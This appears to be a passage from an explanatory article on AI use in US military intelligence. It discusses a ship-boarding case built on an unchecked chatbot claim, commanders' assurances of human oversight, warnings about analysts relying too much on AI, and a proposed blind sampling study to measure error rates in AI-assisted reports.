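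Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, has also urged caution, saying that people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (Washington Examiner, *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military*, 2026). He promised that a person would always be involved (White and Schogol, *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'*, 2026). People were already involved at every stage of the ship case. An analyst questioned the chatbot and sent out the report, and officers prepared the boarding, but apparently none of them compared the claim with the original evidence until the last moment.

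Clark (2025) warned of the problem in *The Dangers of Overreliance* several months before the ship case. He is a retired colonel who served as an intelligence officer in special operations units and later created a data-literacy course that the US Army uses widely. Such courses may help, although the evidence on training from West Point is uncertain.

One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Supporters could answer that it can also help people reject one faster, as Palantir's new checks are meant to do. The ship case can't show which happens more often, because nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were right, or how often analysts working without AI make equally serious mistakes.

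The Pentagon could find out by having specialists check random samples of both kinds of report without knowing which were which. The samples would need to be large. If the specialists found no serious errors in 300 AI-assisted reports, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. In a command that issues 10,000 reports a year, that would mean up to 100 serious errors.
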